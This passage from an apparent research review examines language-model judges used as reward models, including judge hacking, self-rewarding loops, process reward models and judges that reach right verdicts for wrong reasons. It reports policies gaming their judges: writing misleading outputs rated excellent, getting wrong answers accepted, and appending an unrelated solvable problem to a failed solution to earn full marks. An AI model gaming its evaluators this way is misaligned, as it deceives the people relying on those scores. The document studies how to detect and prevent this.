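The strategy worked less well on Arena-Hard's other set of prompts, which are mostly difficult programming and mathematics questions. The same policy scored only 39.1% on them. The Qwen policies didn't match the Llama policy's benchmark results, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. But a Llama policy trained by a reasoning judge that compares two responses scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, almost level with o3 on both, and its outputs were also misleading.

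One plausible explanation is that both kinds of small judge had exploitable errors, but the gold judge mostly didn't share those of the non-reasoning judges, so the gold score fell when a policy exploited them. The reasoning judges had imitated the gold judge closely enough to share some of its errors, which the gold judge couldn't catch. This inference may not cover the whole run. Some of the slow improvement before step 700 could be genuine, since the misleading output that Liu and colleagues print comes from step 1,100.

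Gao and colleagues had anticipated both difficulties. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might no longer apply once policies could do so. They also warned that results from a gold reward model might not carry over to real settings, because reward models' errors can be strongly correlated.

### Checking judges against true answers

Creative writing has no answer key, so the gold judge was the only automatic check that Liu and colleagues had. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train two small policies on GSM8K, a set of math problems with known answers. The rewards came from judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with three Qwen2.5 judges, on 200 held-out problems.

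| Judge size | Share of answers the judge accepts, before → after | Share of answers that are correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Wang trained twelve combinations of judge and policy. Acceptance rose in all eleven where he recorded it, but accuracy rose by no more than about four percentage points in any of the twelve. If a gold judge had the same weakness as the training judge, its scores would also rise with little gain in accuracy, and the experimenters would mistake the rise for progress. The accepted wrong answers could be quite ordinary. In one, every step is right until the last sum, which is given as 31 instead of 41.

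Larger judges were more robust, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. But these runs were short, with two to four repeats each, and the judge isn't always the reason accuracy stayed flat. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy still showed no clear improvement.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a direct test of whether one judge's errors carry over to another. Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight model from Google, trained on GSM8K as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, the judge approved more answers but the model's accuracy didn't rise. After two of those runs, the false-positive rate of Qwen3-4B, a judge that had taken no part in the training, was 62% and 64% on the policy's answers, up from 35% before training.

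The same Qwen3-4B judge approved only one or two of 196 wrong answers when it had to solve the problem itself before seeing the policy's solution. Solving the problem first works well for school mathematics, but it depends on the judge being able to work out the answer, and a request for a short story has no single answer.

### Does the small judge need the gold judge's reasoning?

Liu and colleagues ran further experiments to find out what the successful judges had gained from the gold judge. They trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, so these judges learned from the gold judge's scores but not from its reasoning. They also tried giving a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge condensed reasoning in the form of rubrics. The gold judge wrote one for each prompt, and the smaller judge used them both during its training and when scoring the policy.

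| Small judge | What it learned from | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | Scores | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14 billion, non-reasoning | Scores and rubrics | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Scores | 85.1 | Falls |
| 8 billion, reasoning | Scores | 86.0 | Falls |
| 4 billion, reasoning | Scores and gold reasoning | 85.9 | Rises |
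| 8 billion, reasoning | Scores and gold reasoning | 89.3 | Rises |

Rubrics gave the highest agreement in the table but did not stop the gold score from falling. At 4 billion parameters, seeing the gold judge's reasoning added less than one point of agreement, yet it reversed the outcome for the policies. The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues set the gold judge to low, medium or high effort and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. The resulting judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each score. The gold judge gave the lowest scores to policies trained by the low-effort judge and the highest to those trained by the high-effort judge.

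Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, rather than only its verdicts, may be critical. The misleading outputs are also consistent with a less encouraging explanation, which is that imitating the gold judge's reasoning leads a small judge to share more of its errors, so a policy that learns to mislead one will also mislead the other. These experiments can't separate the two explanations because they use the gold score to decide which policies did well. Human ratings of the outputs at several points in training could separate them.

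Reasoning alone doesn't seem to protect a judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter gold judge that gives verdicts without reasoning, so their small judges had no gold reasoning to imitate. Reasoning judges trained with GRPO agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

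With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the answer-only judge reached a peak gold rating of 961 Elo points, which are calculated from the results of many pairwise contests. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. At the same step, the policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated 542. Verdict-only training had raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%, but by the end of the run its policy was rated lower than the off-the-shelf judge's policy.

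This fits the result for reasoning judges trained only on scores, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the answer-only judges were trained by imitation instead of GRPO. The gold judge is also a doubtful standard for stories. It was trained on Reddit votes, matches 79% of them on stories written by people, and may be less reliable on stories generated by a trained policy. A smaller follow-up that used a different judge as the standard was inconclusive.

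### When newer models write the responses

All of these small judges learned from one set of responses and then scored a different set. In Liu and colleagues' chain, the judge's training responses came from existing models, while the policy whose responses it scored kept changing for more than a thousand steps. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a change worsens a judge's scoring when the labels are reliable.

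Singh and colleagues trained three base models as judges, using three training methods. The problems were Olympiad-style mathematics questions with known answers. They sorted language models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved about 45%. Each test item paired a right and a wrong solution from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

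Every judge trained on the weaker models' responses was less accurate on the stronger models' responses. Much of this loss seems to come from the mismatch between the responses a judge was trained on and the ones it judges, because judges trained on the stronger models' responses were, with one exception, more accurate on those than on the weaker models'. If the loss came only from stronger models making subtler mistakes, these judges would probably have been less accurate on the stronger models' responses too.

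Retraining on the stronger models' responses helped in every case. The gain was small when judges learned by imitating good judgements, and larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of good and bad judgements. With that method, the gain reached 7.6 percentage points for a 24-billion-parameter judge and 4.3 for an 8-billion-parameter one from the same developer. Retrained judges lost little or nothing on the older responses. Continuing to train an old judge on new responses worked about as well as starting again for two of the three base models.

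Judges also did worse on problems that weren't in their training data, even when the responses came from familiar models. Policy training usually combines both changes, since the prompts are new and the responses become less like those the judge was trained on.

The obvious remedy is to update the judge during training with new labels on the policy's latest responses. Gao and colleagues calculated that spreading the same total change in the policy over k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log k to the gold score if α and β stayed the same from round to round. The new labels came from an answer key in Singh and colleagues' experiment, but would come from the gold judge in a chain like Liu and colleagues'. They could correct a non-reasoning judge once its policy began to exploit it, because the gold judge gives those responses low scores, but they would not prevent the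 misleading outputs, which the gold judge would label as excellent.

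## Models that judge their own judgements, without outside labels

The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiment was a separate model, larger than the judges it labelled. A developer can avoid using a separate judge by having a single model write responses, judge them and then judge its own judgements, and can repeat this for many rounds without new labels. But because the model is checking its own judgements, its checks are likely to share the errors they are supposed to catch.

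### Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built an early loop of this kind in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, starting from Meta's Llama 2 70B. They first trained the model on about 3,200 human-written conversations and a smaller set of example evaluations that agreed with human rankings. Outside labels therefore shaped the model's first judgements, but none entered afterwards. Each round went as follows:

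1. The model writes four responses to each new prompt.
2. The same model judges each response several times on a five-point scale, and the average becomes the response's score.
3. The responses with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless the scores are equal.
4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the model more likely to write responses like the winner. The updated model then does both jobs in the next round.

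On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% before the loop to 20.4% after two rounds. Its judgements also came slightly closer to human rankings. But its answers more than doubled in length, and AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long answers, so some of the gain may come from length alone.

This loop doesn't train the judging directly. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) added that training in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, using the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model writes several judgements of the same response, then acts as a meta-judge and compares them two at a time. Elo ratings computed from these comparisons rank the judgements, and the best and worst form a pair for DPO, alongside the usual pairs of responses.

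The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, this time corrected for length, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. On Arena-Hard it rose from 20.6% to 29.1%. The same loop without the meta-judge reached about 35% on AlpacaEval 2, so most of that gain came from training on responses, and training on judgements added a few points.

Wu and colleagues found biases at both levels. The judge favoured long responses, so they chose the shorter response when several had scores near the top. The meta-judge's choice depended partly on which judgement came first, so they ran each comparison in both orders. The third bias was harder to deal with. After one round of training, the meta-judge almost always preferred whichever judgement gave the higher score, and the judge's scores drifted towards the maximum of 5. The loop still chooses a best and a worst response when the judge gives nearly everything a 5, but the scores then provide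 little basis for the choice.

### How forced choices add up

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, argue that these forced choices are how bias accumulates over rounds. Suppose a model scores two good responses 4.3 and 4.2. The preference pair records only which one won, so it looks the same as a pair with scores of 5 and 1. DPO then minimises

loss = −log σ(h), where h = β·[ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ]

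Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as h grows, so training widens the gap between the two responses even though the model had almost no preference between them. This more confident model then labels the next round's data.

Wang and colleagues experimented with models of about 7 billion parameters, which were poor at writing judgements. When such a model scored responses by writing judgements, its performance fell in the first round. They therefore used log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score, which measures how much more probable a response has become since the start of training. With this score, training affects the model's later judgements more directly. If training happens to favour some kind of response, that kind becomes more probable and so scores higher in the next round.

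CREAM's remedy is to compare the current model's rankings with those of the model from the round before. Each model ranks the same five responses, which gives ten pairs. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The consistency rate is

C = (τ + 1)/2

so C is simply the share of pairs in the same order. If the models agree on eight of the ten pairs, τ is 0.6 and C is 0.8. The reasoning is that the order of two nearly equal responses will flip from one model to the next, while a clear difference will survive.

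The training objective then mixes each pair with its reverse:

loss = −C·log σ(h) − (1 − C)·log σ(−h)

This loss is lowest when σ(h) = C. With C at 0.8, training stops widening the gap once the model gives the winner an 80% chance of being better. With C at 0.5, training pushes the gap towards zero.

The table gives average accuracy for a Llama 3 model on five sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic questions.

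| Rounds completed | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

Ordinary self-rewarding gains less than a point, then loses more in each round. CREAM gains about three and a half points by the third round, then loses one of them. The loss in the left-hand column is consistent with accumulating bias, and CREAM prevents most of it.

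It is less clear that CREAM works by spotting near-ties. The algorithm averages C over all prompts and applies that one level of caution to every pair in the round, so it treats near-ties and obvious wins alike. Wang and colleagues also tried a constant chosen by hand, which scored 80.9% after one round and 81.3% after two. In the first round, the two versions differ only in one number, so the 0.8-point gap between them may be partly due to chance.

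The paper gives C for that round as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in another, so its value is uncertain. A value below 0.5 would mean training the model slightly against its own rankings.

Consistency also can't detect a bias that both models have. If a model always ranks bulleted responses higher, its successor will probably do the same, and C will be high. In the second round of CREAM, successive models agreed on 92% of pairs, but the models' accuracy at picking the better response never exceeded about 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, both models would be wrong on at least 22% of them.

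An outside reward model makes a more independent comparison. Using one to calculate C raised the older and weaker Llama 2's accuracy after one round from 48.8% to 50.2%, but made no real difference for Llama 3. Llama 2 did much worse when it relied on its own judgement. It reached 50.5% after two rounds with CREAM, compared with 59.4% when the outside model chose the preference pairs with help from the tasks' correct answers. Llama 3 did slightly better with CREAM (83.4% against 82.1%).

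### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. In their analysis, the model writes no judgement, and a response's score is log π(y), the log of the probability that the current model gives it. In each round, the model samples n pairs of responses and trains to raise its expected score without moving too far from the previous model.

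Let y* be the model's own most probable response to a prompt. The main theorem bounds the share of prompts on which, after T rounds, the model gives y* a probability of 1 − δ or less:

share ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The symbol ≲ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The other quantities are:

- c, the lowest probability that any model in the run, including the first, gives to its top response on any prompt;
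- γ, the smallest gap in log-probability between a top response and its closest rival;
- κ₀, the average over prompts of 1 divided by the first model's probability for its top response.

The theorem assumes that c and γ are above zero, that training can represent the ideal updated model, and that a training constant shrinks as n grows. Fu and colleagues emphasise the second term in the brackets, which contains the starting model's influence and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

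The definitions don't support a conclusion that strong. Because c covers the first model too, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, and the second term can't be larger than the first, so extra rounds can at most halve the bound. The first term can also be very large for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in 38,000.

The bigger limitation is that the theorem doesn't refer to whether a response is good. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the false claim that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain, and 40% to the correct answer. In the simplest version of the update, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. The wrong answer's probability rises from 60% to 69%, 84%, 96% and then 99.8%. This run meets the theorem's conditions, and the model becomes almost certain of its own top response,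 as the theorem guarantees.

So the assumptions allow systematic bias. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds don't aim to match an external preference. But they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, and the example contradicts that description.

The same arithmetic also explains how self-rewarding can help. If a model starts out giving the correct answer 60% of the time, after four rounds it gives that answer almost always. This improvement stops once the model reliably gives its top answer, and it can't correct a top answer that was wrong to begin with. The proofs cover general finite sets of models and a simple linear family, and the paper leaves full Transformer networks, the kind behind current language models, to future work.

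### Taking many verifications of each solution

A model can also check each solution many times before training on its own judgements. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) labelled mathematical solutions this way, without access to the correct answers. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for writing proofs, labels some of its data in a similar way.

Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then acted as the verifier and marked every step as correct or incorrect. Rahman and colleagues compared several ways of turning its output into training labels:

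- Single verification uses one pass.
- Meta-critique has the verifier criticise its own first pass and write a corrected version.
- Outcome consistency takes 16 passes and a majority vote on whether the solution is right, then keeps one verification that agrees with the vote.
- Step consistency votes on every step separately and keeps a verification that matches all the results.
- Reference-guided labelling gives the verifier the correct final answer.

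They trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter process reward model on each set of labels, one that only marks the steps and one that also writes its reasons. They tested the models on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions in which human experts marked the first mistake, if any. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with a mistake and accuracy on solutions without one.

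| Source of the labels | F1, marks only | F1, marks and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome consistency | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome consistency, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step consistency | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 66.4 | 63.2 |

In this experiment, meta-critique, where the verifier comments on its own work, and voting over fresh attempts both beat a single pass. Voting helped more, but it needs 16 passes, while meta-critique needs three. When the verifier criticised a verification that had already won a vote, the score rose by 0.3 in one version and fell by 1.3 in the other.

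Surprisingly, step consistency beat labels made with the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a verifier given the correct answer focuses less on the steps, so it tends to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. The table doesn't include step-by-step voting with the correct answer, which would show whether the answer itself does harm or a single pass isn't enough to use it well.

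The researchers also marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the labels. Single verification matched their marks on 76% of steps, and step consistency on 89%. If every pass had an independent 24% chance of being wrong on each step, a majority of 16 would be right nearly 99% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreement therefore probably comes from steps that the verifier gets wrong repeatedly, which voting does not correct, although some of it could be mistakes by the researchers.

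The paper doesn't give the 32-billion-parameter verifier's own score on ProcessBench, so these results don't show whether the student beat it. A second run allows that comparison, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote the solutions, verified them and served as the starting point for the student. The model scored 52.2 on ProcessBench without further training, 61.8 after training on its own single verifications and 65.1 after training on step-consistency labels.

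So a model can learn to judge better than it did when it wrote the labels. Most of the gain came even without voting, perhaps because training on so many labels averaged out their random mistakes. Some may also come from practice at the task, since the untrained model was a general-purpose assistant.

Rahman and colleagues then used the step-consistency judges to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% after training with the correct answers. Training with the judge that writes reasons instead raised the score to 47.4%, and training with the judge that only marks steps raised it to 44.1%. Here again, the judge with the higher F1 score on fixed solutions, the one that only marks steps, produced the weaker policy.

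Voting worked much less well as a reward during training. When the policy was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, it at first did as well as it did when trained on correct answers. After 150 steps it collapsed, because it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Voting on a fixed set of solutions can't cause this, since the solutions don't change in response to the vote.

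The trained judges could also be exploited. Policies learned to end a failed solution with an unrelated problem that they could solve. The judge evaluated the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Even with voting, the successful runs depended on a mechanical check from outside the loop, which rejected any output with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

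### Learning from a model's probabilities

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, don't ask the model for written verifications at all. They place a plus sign after each step of a solution that is supposed to be correct and a minus sign after the first mistake, then read off the probabilities that a language model gives to those signs. The score for a first mistake at step j is

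S(j) = log p⁻(j) + the sum of log p⁺(t) over all earlier steps t

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3. The proposal that step 3 is the first mistake has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. The proposal that all three steps are correct has only 0.22.

The language model scores many solutions together in one long text, so the proposed labels for earlier solutions act as examples for later ones. The process reward model, uPRM, starts from the same language model and is trained by reinforcement learning to propose the labels with the highest joint score. An entropy term discourages it from becoming certain too early.

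This setup can also reward agreement over truth. The joint score could become very high when every solution in the text had the same label, regardless of which solutions were actually wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for this.

With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the teacher, uPRM reached an average F1 score of 48 on the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the teacher's own probabilities, read one solution at a time. The gains were largest on the two hardest parts, at about 13 points each. But uPRM scored lower than the same teacher prompted as a critic, both overall and on each of the four parts. Rahman and colleagues report an average of 52.2 for the teacher prompted this way.

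Accuracy on ProcessBench didn't predict how useful uPRM would be. When uPRM picked the best of eight answers from a mathematics model, the average accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% to 60.8% for nine supervised reward models. The range is so narrow that this test hardly distinguishes good reward models from bad ones.

Gadetsky and colleagues also trained sPRM, a supervised version with the same architecture, on the same solutions with human step labels. In reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics policy began exploiting sPRM's errors in fewer than 50 iterations, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy did so after several hundred. Both policies completed training with uPRM without any sign of exploiting it. With uPRM, the smaller policy averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when the reward came from checking final answers.

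This did not hold for every policy. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit both reward models before training ended, so human labels alone didn't protect sPRM. Gadetsky and colleagues say that uPRM's greater robustness is not yet fully explained. The entropy term may contribute, since it discourages extreme scores much as CREAM's mixed objective does.

The method also needs a language model that can process many solutions at once and already has some ability to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that uPRM may be less accurate than the best supervised models at locating mistakes.

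### Questions the judge cannot answer

All the evidence that students can improve on their teachers' labels comes from math problems on which the teacher was often right. Voting and training can draw on knowledge that a model applies unreliably, but they can't supply knowledge it lacks.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this limit in *No Free Labels*. People labelled 1,200 responses from language models as correct or incorrect, and language-model judges then graded the same responses. The questions came from existing datasets and a new, difficult set on business and finance. The judges' grades agreed much less with the human labels on questions that the judges couldn't answer correctly themselves. High overall agreement could hide this, because the easier questions raised the average.

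Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person restored much of its agreement with people. The quality of that answer mattered more than the size of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written answers agreed with people more often than the far more capable GPT-4o did with model-written answers.

The apparent conflict with ScalePRM, where labels made with the correct answer were worse than labels made by voting, comes from a difference in the tasks. Krumdick and colleagues asked whether a whole response was correct, which a reference answer largely settles. ScalePRM's verifier had to find the faulty step, and a final answer contains little information about where a solution went wrong.

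## Right verdicts reached for wrong reasons

A judge that picks between two responses at random still matches the label half the time, so a judge's accuracy overstates how often it has found the difference that makes one response better.

Suppose a judge finds the decisive difference in a share k of pairs, always picks the better response in those, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy A, and the share of its right verdicts that are lucky guesses, are

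A = k + (1 − k)/2

lucky share = (1 − A)/A

A judge with 75% accuracy has found the decisive difference in only half the pairs, and a third of its right verdicts are luck.

A judge trained only on its verdicts earns 1 for finding the difference between two responses and 0.5 on average for guessing. Shortcuts weaken this incentive to read carefully. If the longer response wins 70% of the time, a judge that always picks it earns 0.7 on average, so careful reading can add at most 0.3.

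### How often judges give the wrong reasons

RM-NLHF, the four-stage system described earlier, uses human critiques to help train a judge. Before building it, Wang and colleagues measured how often existing judges reach the right verdict for flawed reasons. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score how much each judge's reasons overlapped with the human critique on pairs from HelpSteer3.

RM-R1-7B, a small judge that had gone through verdict-only training, gave flawed reasons for 44.24% of its right verdicts. The share was 33.62% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong verdicts almost never came with sound reasons.

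These three judges were about 65%, 80% and 82% accurate on HelpSteer3, for which the coin-toss formula gives lucky shares of 54%, 24% and 22%. Guessing could therefore explain much of what Wang and colleagues found, although the two stronger judges gave flawed reasons somewhat more often than the formula predicts.

Wang and colleagues also tested the measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels on 45. When Gemini 2.5 Pro assessed the same critiques without seeing what the human annotators had written, it matched only 36. The cheaper gpt-5-mini matched 42 with the human reasons and 24 without them, which is about chance. A meta reward model evidently benefits a lot from comparing critiques with human reasons. But the sample is small, and four errors in 49 leave the percentages above uncertain by several points.

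### Two judges with the same accuracy

Flawed reasons would matter less if the judges that gave them still trained good policies. Lai and colleagues tested this while developing R-Align. Their benchmark supplies reference reasons for each pair, and Gemini 3 Pro acts as the meta reward model. It lists the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or a missed instruction, and then checks whether the judge's reasons name them. A vague remark that one response has more detail doesn't count. Three measures follow:

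label accuracy = share of all pairs on which the verdict is right

spurious correctness = share of right verdicts whose reasons the meta reward model rejects

fidelity score = label accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

The fidelity score is the share of all pairs where both the verdict and the reasons pass. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a judge built for evaluation, with Qwen3-14B, a smaller general-purpose model.

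| Test set | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each judge was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy earned +1 when the judge preferred its response to a fixed response from another model, and −1 otherwise. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate benchmarks of science, mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The trainer counted overlong responses as losses, so longer answers probably don't fully explain the collapse.

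This pair shows that judges with equal accuracy can train very different policies, but it doesn't show that the wrong reasons caused the collapse. The two judges also differ in size, starting model and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy. Lai and colleagues write that high spurious correctness directly drives policies to degenerate, but this comparison can't establish that.

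The published figures suggest that RRM-32B may have learned shortcuts that predict the label, which would give it the kind of patterned errors that a policy can exploit. If every wrong verdict has wrong reasons, as the RM-NLHF measurement indicates, then RRM-32B gave wrong reasons on 69% of HelpSteer3 pairs and still picked the right response in 64% of those. Qwen3-14B gave wrong reasons on 56% of pairs and picked the right response in 53% of those, which is close to chance.

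### Rewarding the reasons as well

In a more controlled test, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges, once with a reward based only on the verdict and once with R-Align's reward, which also requires a meta reward model to approve the judge's reasons. Using Gemini 3 Pro as the meta reward model throughout training would have cost too much, so they used gpt-oss-120b instead. Its decisions agreed fairly well with Gemini's, with F1 scores of 84 to 91 on the three test sets.

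When gpt-oss-120b is itself the judge, 37.9% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3 have the wrong reasons, which is hardly better than the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model it was supervising. R-Align depends on it being easier to compare reasons with a reference than to come up with them.

The table shows how the judges changed and how the policies they trained scored on average across eight benchmarks. The policy scored 53.9 before training.

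| Judge | Label accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, PPE-Preference | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 24.6% | 45.2% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 25.9% | 47.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 21.7% | 34.9% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% | 59.1 |
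| 14B, verdict-only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 26.9% | 61.7 |

Verdict-only training made the 14-billion-parameter judge slightly more accurate on HelpSteer3 but made its reasons clearly worse on all three test sets. When its reasons were wrong, its verdicts were right 59% of the time, up from 53%, as one would expect if it had learned better shortcuts. R-Align improved both accuracy and reasons. Verdict-only training hardly changed the quality of the smaller judge's reasons, so it doesn't always make them worse.

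Policies trained with R-Align's judges averaged 2.1 and 2.3 points more than those trained with verdict-only judges of the same size. With the larger judge, the biggest gains were on WildBench, Arena-Hard and MultiChallenge, which test conversation and general requests. With the smaller one, R-Align's policy did worse on MultiChallenge and on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The policy scored 67.6% on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition before training. Its score fell to 58.3% with the smaller verdict-only judge and to 64.2% with the smaller R-Align judge, so better reasons reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

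The 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge is an exception in the table. It gave wrong reasons more often than the same model without further training, yet its policy did slightly better.

Lai and colleagues correlated each measure with the policy average across all the judges they tested, including RRM-32B. On HelpSteer3 the correlation was 0.95 for the fidelity score and only 0.37 for label accuracy. Without RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed, the gap is much smaller, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.81 for the six judges in the table. On the other two test sets the fidelity score keeps a wider lead, 0.81 against 0.66 and 0.92 against 0.65. It still looks like the better predictor, but six policies are too few to establish how much better, and label accuracy is a better predictor than the published correlations imply.

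The comparison is also limited because R-Align's judges learned from reference reasons that Gemini, a much stronger model, had written or edited, while the verdict-only judges did not. Some of the improvement may come from the information in those reasons about what was wrong with the responses. A verdict-only judge first trained to imitate the same reasons would be a fairer baseline.

### Who wrote the reference reasons?

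Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to prepare the references and to decide which judges agreed with them. They also tested it as a judge, and it had the lowest rates of spurious correctness, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference. A reasoning version of GPT-5 had the next-lowest rates, at 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%.

RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain labels without reasons, so Gemini received each label and was instructed to explain why the preferred response was better, without choosing the winner itself. If an annotator chose carelessly, Gemini would still produce a plausible justification, and a judge would have to give the same justification to pass.

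On PPE-Preference, Gemini seems especially likely to have been agreeing with itself. Its label accuracy was 62.7%, lower than Qwen3-14B's 65.2%, yet when it did match the label, its reasons almost always matched the reference. If Gemini were unusually good at predicting human preferences, it would presumably have matched more of the labels too.

On HelpSteer3, Gemini had less freedom because it was merging comments from three annotators and was instructed to treat their findings as true. Its spurious correctness was highest there, but still about half of GPT-5's. So Gemini's lead doesn't come entirely from inventing the reference, although people didn't write the final text on any of the three test sets.

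Lai and colleagues checked the meta reward model, Gemini, against human annotators. The annotators judged whether the reasons in 53 HelpSteer3 judgements by Qwen3-14B, all with the right verdict, were consistent with the reference. Gemini's F1 score against their answers was 0.90. This is good evidence that Gemini can compare two sets of reasons. It doesn't answer the concern about self-agreement, because the annotators didn't assess whether the reference was right, and none of the 53 judgements came from Gemini.

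In the appendix, Lai and colleagues also point out that strong models from different companies have low spurious correctness, which they take as a sign that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. The models could instead be explaining their verdicts in similar ways that differ from people's.

The choice of measure affects the numbers. On HelpSteer3, RM-NLHF found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of right verdicts with flawed reasons was 26.10%, using the annotators' own critiques as the reference. R-Align found 12.4%, using Gemini 3 Pro's synthesis of those critiques. Comparing judges under a single measure is safer than relying on any absolute rate, except where one of the judges wrote the reference.

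### Matching human reasons one at a time

A separate team at Alibaba, where RM-NLHF also originated, built RationaleRM, which stays closer to what annotators wrote. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split the HelpSteer3 comments into atomic reasons, each covering one specific point. Their benchmark has 1,000 pairs, with an average of 4.37 human reasons each.

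A judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict. Another language model scores how well each one matches each human reason, from 0 to 1. The judge's reasons are then paired with the human ones to give the highest total score. Each reason can be used only once, so one broad complaint can't count as a match for several specific ones. The judge's rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human reasons, averaged over all the response pairs.

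In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both choose the response that the annotators preferred. o3's reasons include that the other response exceeds the limit and omits the game's name, and they match three of the annotators' four reasons. o3-mini credits the preferred response for its emoji and for a heading that labels the advertisements as under 100 characters, but it doesn't check their length, and its reasons match none of the four.

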